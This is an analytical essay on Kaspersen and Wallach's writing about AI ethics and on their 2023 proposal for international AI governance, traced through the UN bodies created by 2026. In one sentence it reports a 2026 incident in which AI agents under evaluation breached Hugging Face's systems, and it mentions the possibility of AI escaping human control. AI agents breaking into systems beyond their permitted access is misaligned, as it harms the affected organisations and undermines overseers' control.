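In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) proved that in a competitive economy where doubling both machines and labour doubles output, the labour share that yields the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If labour's share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises average wages. They estimated that it was above that level in the United States and eleven other industrial countries, and that its decline accounted for about 16 per cent of American real wage growth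 between 1954 and 2019. However, if firms' market power lowers the share, wages should fall. Even when the average wage rises, some workers may lose, and inequality grows because a minority own most of the capital.

If owners took all the gains across the economy, average pay would stay flat while output per worker grew. With productivity growing by 2 per cent a year, labour's share would fall by about one percentage point annually. It has actually fallen by 1.6 points in total since the pandemic began. Kaspersen and Wallach were therefore right that automation can widen inequality but wrong that owners take all the gains.

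Their claim is closer to the truth for people who lose their jobs, since a translator replaced by software may get nothing from it. There is some early evidence of such losses. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, found that generative AI had not broadly transformed the labour market by that date. But it cites payroll data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to other workers.

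### Human rights as a starting point

Kate Jones, a fellow of the London institute Chatham House, welcomed the call for a reset but thought that the principles for it already existed. In *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance*, which Carnegie Council published in February 2023, she complained that the ethics debate starts over with every new product. She argued that human rights were already widely accepted and that agreement on new global norms was very unlikely, an argument that also applies to the new institutions Kaspersen and Wallach went on to propose. In her view, AI ethicists treat "fairness" as a new puzzle even though courts have spent seventy years deciding what it requires in particular cases. In a longer paper for Chatham House, she also noted that human rights hardly featured at the largest conferences on responsible AI.

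Facial recognition shows how the approach would work. A government that interferes with people's privacy must have a basis in law and a legitimate purpose, such as preventing crime, and the interference must be necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Police who use cameras to collect vast records of everyone's movements would fail this test, though a system that keeps such collection to a minimum might pass.

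This human rights approach is more exact than anything in the January essay, which mentions rights only in its last lines. It works best for surveillance and discrimination. It helps less with the question of who gains from automation, because human rights treaties bind governments. Jones also cites corporate responsibilities that governments endorsed at the UN in 2011, but these are not binding law. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has never ratified the main treaty on economic and social rights.

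### Banal and radical evil

The harshest of the joint essays, Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?*, appeared on 5 June 2023. Kaspersen and Wallach wrote it with Kobi Leins, an international lawyer who has worked on disarmament and digital ethics, according to Circus Bazaar's *Kobi Leins*. The essay draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Nazi deportations. Arendt was struck by how ordinary Eichmann seemed and wrote of the "banality of evil". She had earlier used "radical evil" for the treatment of human beings as superfluous.

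The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary people can do great evil by carrying out their tasks without questioning them.
2. Generative AI encourages this, because it states falsehoods with confidence and lets people blame a system for their own decisions.
3. Radical evil consists in treating human beings as superfluous.
4. Much AI development aims to make human effort redundant, since a machine needs no salary or sick leave.
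5. Well-meaning people who pursue that aim without safeguards may therefore bring about radical evil.

Kaspersen, Leins and Wallach limited the comparison, writing that AI developers are not committing evil as Eichmann did, that AI systems are not like gas chambers, and that they did not want to trivialise Nazi crimes. They called the elimination of jobs "arguably evil" only if nobody gives displaced workers another way to get what they need for a meaningful life.

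The part about banality is more convincing. A benefits officer who cuts off a family because "the system" flagged it has stopped judging, even if no one in the office meant any harm. The point about banality also reveals a weakness in Wallach's October 2021 advice to look for the option that brings "a natural quieting of the mind", because an easy mind is a poor sign that someone has chosen well. Formosa points out in *Is Radical Evil Banal?* that Eichmann had a conscience, but that it would probably have troubled him only if he had failed in what he saw as his duty.

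The step from redundant effort to superfluous people is much weaker. Chignell (2019) explains in *Evil, Unintelligibility, Radicality* that Arendt told the philosopher Karl Jaspers in 1951 that radical evil had to do with "making human beings as human beings superfluous", which she distinguished from using them as mere means to an end. An employer who automates a job did value the worker as a means and has found a cheaper one. That may be unjust, but the worker keeps a legal identity, the ability to make moral choices, and a capacity to act in unexpected ways. According to Formosa, the camps destroyed all three. The motives also differ. Firms automate work to make money, but Arendt stressed in a 1946 letter, quoted in Public Seminar's *thought defying evil* (2013), that the killers acted without regard to economic usefulness.

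Chignell offers the best support for the essay. He argues that markets, corporations and AI may make people superfluous "in yet another way" and so make a new form of radical evil possible, though he considers the end of some back-breaking jobs a good thing. This would become a serious possibility if people who could not find work also lost their income, their political influence and eventually their rights. Abandoning displaced workers might amount to treating them as superfluous, but replacing their labour does not by itself, so the argument depends mostly on the condition about providing for them.

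Arendt discussed automation directly in *The Human Condition* (1958), which Kaspersen and Wallach had cited in January. Fox's thesis on the book quotes its warning of "a society of laborers without labor", people who have lost "the only activity left to them". This warning expresses the worry about meaning without comparing anything to genocide.

### Whether existential risk is a distraction

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In November 2021 Kaspersen and Wallach complained that the most headline-grabbing research on AI and ethics tended to be about "far-horizon existential risks", and they wanted the public to hear more about harms already under way. Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022) makes their case at length. It criticises the view, popularised by the philosopher William MacAskill, that protecting the many people who may live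 in the future is a moral priority.

Part of their case was about resources. They wrote that it would be absurd to spend a quarter of everything humanity has on asteroid defence but sensible to spend something, and that there is no obvious rule for deciding how much. They argued that money spent on speculative threats cannot be spent on today's diseases. They also suspected vested interests, and imagined a billionaire whose technology does harm now and might wipe out humanity later. The billionaire could fund thinkers who concentrate on the later danger, persuading the public that someone was handling the "big" threat and so heading off regulation of the present harm. Kaspersen and Wallach did not accuse MacAskill of bad faith, and conceded that preventing human extinction was a good aim that might need more funding.

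*carnegie council misunderstands longtermism*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objected that governments can work on present and future problems at once. Some readers disagreed, saying that the UN can spend its money only once and that much climate spending had come out of foreign aid budgets. Another reader pointed out that MacAskill calls the long term a key priority, not the only one.

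Research on existential risk and research on present-day harms compete for money when a budget is fixed, but a private donor who worries about extinction might not otherwise have paid for research on biased hiring software. Kaspersen and Wallach wrote that research on harmful present-day uses was hard "if not impossible" to fund, but gave no figures. Attention may not be fixed, since a politician alarmed about one danger may take more interest in the others.

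In *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles*, a May 2023 Carnegie Council essay that first appeared in *Fortune*, Wallach discussed the reaction to a tweet about AI by Senator Chris Murphy. Murphy had written "Something is coming. We aren't ready", and researchers attacked him for spreading hype. Wallach thought both sides had a point, but that companies would find it easier to ignore ethics if its advocates fought one another.

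He sorted their concerns into three "baskets": social justice and human rights, threats to human existence, and the use of AI to make decisions, as in self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Misuse and unemployment cut across all of them. He was sympathetic to every basket, but described himself as a "friendly skeptic" about the more futuristic existential worries. He cited a 2022 poll in which, he said, half of AI experts expected AI to grow exponentially smarter than humans by 2059. (The survey's estimate was actually an even chance that machines would by then outperform people at every task.)

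Twelve days later, Wallach and Kaspersen were less conciliatory in their essay with Leins, warning that "excessive fixation" on the risks of the technology itself drew attention away from who controls it. Yet they also softened their earlier position. The three recalled that they had often called existential risk a distraction, and wondered whether the fear of artificial general intelligence was a metaphor for the evil purposes people have for AI. They then admitted that nobody knew whether more advanced systems would soon exceed human understanding and control. That possibility, taken literally, is the main worry of the researchers they had criticised.

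The suspicion about vested interests has also become harder to sustain as a general explanation. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. A billionaire trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to arrange such a request. The letter shows that many people with inside knowledge take the danger seriously enough to ask for something that could cost their employers money. It does not show how large the risk is, and it does not clear the industry of self-interest, because employees are not owners and a slower pace could protect the leading companies from new rivals.

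The word "far-horizon" has dated the most. In January 2023, Kaspersen and Wallach wrote that a model like ChatGPT can return only what people have put into it, and that such models were nowhere near having common-sense reasoning. This was a common view of ChatGPT that winter, but it is now wrong about what models can do. In November 2026, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, so nobody could have fed a model the answer.

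Kaspersen and Wallach also said that ChatGPT did not understand the depth of meaning that its words carry. That is a separate claim, which the proof about prime numbers does not refute. Current models have a good deal of understanding in mathematics, if understanding means using ideas correctly in new cases. But the proof is not evidence for or against a model's ability to grasp what a word such as "grief" means to someone who has lost a parent.

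Most of what they feared depends on how well a system performs. A firm can replace an accountant with a model that understands nothing, provided the accounts are right, so better models make their concern about work more pressing. A system could also escape human control without understanding anything in the deeper sense. The proof does not show that a model would try to escape, but it makes the danger harder to set aside as a problem for the distant future.

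## Their plan for international governance of AI

The initiative published a plan, Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), on 5 July, a month after the essay on evil. The short concept note, written with IEEE, drew on two workshops that the initiative and IEEE's standards association had organised in June. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, hosted one in Paris, and the ITU hosted the other in Geneva.

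The note lists 24 participants, among them Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU, Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, and Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry. According to the note, taking part did not imply endorsing the framework or any idea in it, so the list is not evidence that UNESCO or the ITU approved the plan.

The framework has five parts:

1. A neutral technical organisation would keep track of which laws, practices and standards have won the widest acceptance around the world.
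2. A Global AI Observatory (GAIO) would collect standardised reports on AI systems in use, publish an annual report and keep four registries.
3. A norm-setting body would promote compliance with global standards and have limited powers of enforcement. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office might build it together, with technical support from groups such as IEEE.
4. A toolbox would let assessors test and certify whether systems meet the standards. Companies that develop AI systems, or the tools for assessing them, could not act as assessors.
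5. Software and hardware tools, which the note calls "regulation in a box", would help people audit AI systems and would be free to everyone.

The first part would identify the standards, and the fourth would test systems against them with tools from the fifth. The observatory would record the results, and the norm-setting body would act when a system failed. The drafters wanted the observatory immediately and proposed housing it in an existing organisation because a new global body would take too long to create.

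In a follow-up paper, *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen listed Wallach's governance coordinating committees among the earlier names for something similar to the observatory. The observatory adds the more definite job of keeping records to that old idea.

### One faulty system in four registries

The four registries cover new and expected applications, the history of each system, harmful incidents, and the provenance of data, code and models. A hypothetical program that recommends insulin doses illustrates how the registries would work together.

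The maker enters the program in the registry of new applications before releasing it. A regulator in Kenya sees the entry and asks how the program performs on patients with kidney disease, who often need less insulin. Kenya can't afford its own trial, but the registry of system histories holds the results of a Canadian trial and a list of updates. The results look good, and Kenyan hospitals install the program.

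After an update in March, a hospital in Nairobi finds three patients with dangerously low blood sugar and suspects a nurse's mistake. A hospital in Lisbon has two similar cases and suspects the same. Once both report to the incident registry, somebody can see that all five cases followed the update and involved patients with kidney disease. The provenance registry then shows that the maker had retrained the program on records from a clinic with hardly any such patients, and that two other companies had bought the same records. Regulators can check those companies' products before they hurt anyone.

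All of this depends on people filing reports. A hospital may not report for fear of a lawsuit, and the maker would rather blame the nurse. The framework does not specify who must report or the consequences for not reporting. Wallach and colleagues later suggested confidential channels for whistleblowers, which would help an engineer who knew about the clinic's records. But a provenance registry needs routine disclosure from the maker, who may consider the source of its data a trade secret.

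### The fuller observatory proposal

The day after the framework appeared, the Council published a longer case for the observatory, with a detailed design, written by six people other than Wallach and Kaspersen. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) models the observatory on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has summarised climate science for governments since 1988. One of the six, Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London, had taken part in the workshops.

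Mulgan and colleagues gave the observatory six tasks:

- keep a database of incidents;
- register the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects;
- gather basic facts about spending and use;
- run working groups on areas such as jobs and health care;
- offer governments model laws;
- publish an annual report with scenarios for the next two or three years.

They would choose systems for the register by the number of people affected, the hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. An AI homework tutor with fifty million users would qualify on the first two measures, and a program that advises judges on a few thousand prison sentences would qualify on the third. They did not say how to weigh the three measures against each other.

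The observatory that Mulgan and colleagues proposed is also the more modest of the two. It would concentrate on facts and analysis and leave prescription to governments, whereas the framework proposed reports on whether systems comply with agreed standards. Governments would probably find this approach easier to accept, since none of them would risk an unfavorable assessment.

The climate panel is an awkward model because it is slow. Its assessments come out every six or seven years, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and a report on AI that took so long would be out of date by the time it appeared. Mulgan and colleagues recognized this problem and proposed quick assessments that draw on thousands of scientists and citizens. But the climate panel is slow because outside experts and governments review its drafts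 and governments approve the final report. This process helps governments trust the panel, so a faster body would have to earn their trust some other way.

### The submission to the UN and "middleware"

On 29 September 2023 Wallach and Kaspersen submitted Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy on technology. It combines four texts: the framework, the abstract of the soft-law paper, the proposal by Mulgan and colleagues, and a new paper by Kaspersen alone.

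In their soft-law paper, Wallach and colleagues explained what governments could do before agreeing on a treaty. They held that only the norm-setting body needs one. A treaty or a UN resolution would strengthen the observatory, but it could start without either. They pointed out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force when governments adopted it in 1948. The declaration is a good precedent for soft law that leads to hard law, but the process was slow. Governments adopted the two treaties that made most of its contents binding in 1966, and the treaties took effect in 1976.

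In *“Middleware” and Modalities for the International Governance of AI*, which the Council published separately on 4 October 2023, Kaspersen described interim bodies that would fill the gap. She called them middleware, after the software that lets otherwise incompatible programs work together. They would connect existing efforts and prepare for binding global rules, ideally in a treaty. She listed seventeen possible activities without ranking them.

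The most developed proposal is the "technology passport", which the framework had mentioned in one sentence. Expert reviewers would stamp a system's passport at important moments, such as when it takes in new data, connects to another system or gets a new purpose. The insulin program would have needed a new stamp in March, and a reviewer who asked what was in the new data might have found the problem before any patient did. Kaspersen also proposed an incident database that accepts anonymous reports and is run by people able to check them.

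Two of Kaspersen's proposals come from arms control. States and companies would use a "declaration portal" to disclose what AI they are developing and using. An assembly like the regular conferences of a treaty's members would discuss banning or restricting dangerous uses, even before a treaty existed. She probably drew both ideas from her years in disarmament, although the paper does not mention her career. They may also have the same weaknesses as arms control. States have an incentive not to declare what their rivals most want to know, and Kaspersen expected national security to limit what they would share.

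### Would states accept enforcement?

States have resisted commitments on much narrower questions. In autumn 2023 they voted on a first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, a non-binding text that stressed the need to address the problem. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China and Israel, abstained. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay in a Yale journal, Nabil cites the vote as a sign of how hard it would be to agree on vaguer risks.

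Wallach and Kaspersen conceded some of this from the start. In Carnegie Council's *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* (2023), a short article that accompanied the framework, they wrote that the norm-setting body might take longer than the rest. Because it is separate from the other four parts, a hostile state can't block all five, but the parts likely to come first can't compel anyone.

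Civil aviation is one possible model for enforcing rules without a world police force. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how countries apply its safety standards and publishes the results. If an airline breaks the rules, member states are expected to keep it out of their airspace, as the Carnegie Endowment explains. Technology passports could work the same way. For example, health ministries could refuse to buy a dosing program that lacks a stamp. Large markets would have the most influence, because a company might redo its tests to sell in Europe but not to sell in a small country.

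The comparison with airlines fails for some of the most worrying systems, because an airline needs a runway, but anyone can download a model once its developer has released it. Enforcement at the point of sale therefore suits products that hospitals, banks and ministries buy, but it would do little to stop criminals or armies from using AI.

### Who makes the tools, and who is neutral?

The fifth part of the framework depends on companies for technical help but gives them no final say over the norms, their enforcement or who receives the tools. This follows from the directors' distrust of self-regulation, but the separation is hard to maintain because building a tool involves decisions about norms. If a company donates a program that checks the insulin software and reports an error only when a dose is wrong by more than 20 per cent, the company has decided how large an error must be to matter.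 A regulator could change that threshold only if someone on its staff knew it existed.

The framework calls for scientists and engineers to continuously audit and adapt the tools. Wallach and colleagues added that an international body could pay for tools that companies have no commercial reason to build, such as ones that trace disinformation, or that governments could build them directly. This is reasonable if somebody funds it, but none of the papers says where the money would come from. Kaspersen also proposed a council of technology firms that would meet officials every quarter to share "governance insights". The firms would have no vote on norms, but they could still influence officials through these meetings.

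IEEE, which co-wrote the framework and employed Kaspersen, also writes AI standards. The framework does not name the neutral organisation that should judge which standards are most widely accepted. If IEEE took the job, it would have a conflict of interest, because it would be comparing its own standards with those of competitors such as the International Organization for Standardization.

Wallach and colleagues defended IEEE against the charge that special interests control its work. They said its standards committees consist of experts, with no seats for governments, and its balloting system makes it hard for any interest to capture the agenda. But they have a connection to IEEE, and fair voting inside a committee doesn't remove the organisation's interest in the success of its own standards. IEEE can't be neutral between itself and another standards body, even if it may well be neutral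 between the United States and China. Kaspersen's middleware paper proposes a better arrangement, a repository of everyone's standards that would deal openly with conflicts of interest and might be run by a body in a university.

### One institution or several

The Carnegie Endowment argued in March 2024 that the search for a single global institution for AI had already faded. It expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Climate policy works like this, with several treaties, a scientific panel, separate funds and smaller groups of countries. The Endowment argued that this arrangement suits AI because different tasks can advance at different speeds, each can have its own members, and work can begin without a treaty. However, institutions may duplicate one another or leave gaps, and governments can choose whichever forum has the weakest requirements.

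Nabil wanted the UN to do less. He argued that nuclear energy is a poor model because it depends on rare physical materials and governments control most of the expertise, whereas private companies lead in AI and the barriers to entry are lower. AI's problems in weapons, human rights and development also need separate treatment. He recommended that existing UN agencies work on the problems they know, mostly through voluntary agreements, and that the UN provide information to poorer countries.

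The framework anticipates much of this by building on existing institutions, and Wallach and colleagues expected to distribute many of the tasks among them. The registry of system histories would do what Nabil wanted for poorer countries. The Endowment also proposed that a scientific body keep a registry of advances in civilian AI. The main disagreement is about coordination. Mulgan and colleagues feared "multiple unconnected efforts" that achieve little, and the observatory was supposed to connect them. That seems right for efforts that collect facts, since splitting reports between two unconnected incident databases could hide the pattern in the insulin cases. Having two forums for debating principles does little harm. The case for a single norm-setting body is much weaker, because different people need to write the rules for hospitals and for armies.

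### What existed by late 2026

The UN has since created two bodies that do part of the observatory's work. Governments agreed in September 2024 to set them up, and the General Assembly adopted their terms of reference without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve three-year terms. Its mandate includes "synthesizing and analyzing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, according to the resolution quoted in Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. It produces annual reports, as the observatory would have done, and shorter briefs in between. Its preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covered seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects and its governance. Xinhua's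 *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists all seven.

Summarising existing research is different from collecting reports. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on a real incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). But that incident was too big to miss. A registry is most useful for cases that would not get a brief, such as that of five patients in two cities.

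The panel's neutrality has also been an issue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Nearly everyone wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 experts work mainly for such companies in the United States. Excluding them would have deprived the panel of people with inside knowledge of the most advanced systems, a difficulty similar to the one the framework has with tools.

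The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss cooperation and share practices. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion of AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The dialogue is close to the "global debate" that the observatory was to organise under the framework. A July 2025 draft of the terms, published by the UN (2025), limited both bodies to non-military AI, as Nabil had advised. This left out military AI, the subject Kaspersen knew best.

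The nearest equivalent to the incident registry is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed outside the UN on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines, and that a French safety group said the text lacked teeth. An alert is faster than a registry and may matter more in an emergency, but a signer has to recognise an incident as serious before sending one. In the insulin case, nobody could do so until someone had compared the reports.

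The promise of outside testing is a weak form of the framework's fourth part, because the words "where appropriate" let a company decide when to be tested. French President Emmanuel Macron later said accepting the Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. This requirement would bring the Call closer to the aviation model, but so far it is only a proposal.

Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, asking governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot manage these alone. The next day he told the Security Council that makers of AI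 should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres's list overlaps with the second and fourth parts of the 2023 framework, and independent oversight could grow into the third. But governments have not agreed to any of it, and he leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade them.

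The similarities do not show that the UN took its ideas from Wallach and Kaspersen. By their own account, they presented the framework to UN officials in July 2023, and Gill's office received their submission that September. But Gill also received the letter that Nabil based his essay on, and that letter gave nearly opposite advice about a new agency. Several people proposed an AI version of the climate panel that year, and the framework mentions that Guterres had already proposed a high-level panel to consider international oversight.

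Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of the UN University's policy research centre, refers to the observatory in his 2024 book *The Forever Crisis*, according to a note the Council added to the proposal by Mulgan and colleagues. This one citation from within the UN system shows that the idea reached a UN researcher, but it is not evidence that the idea shaped the terms governments adopted in 2025.
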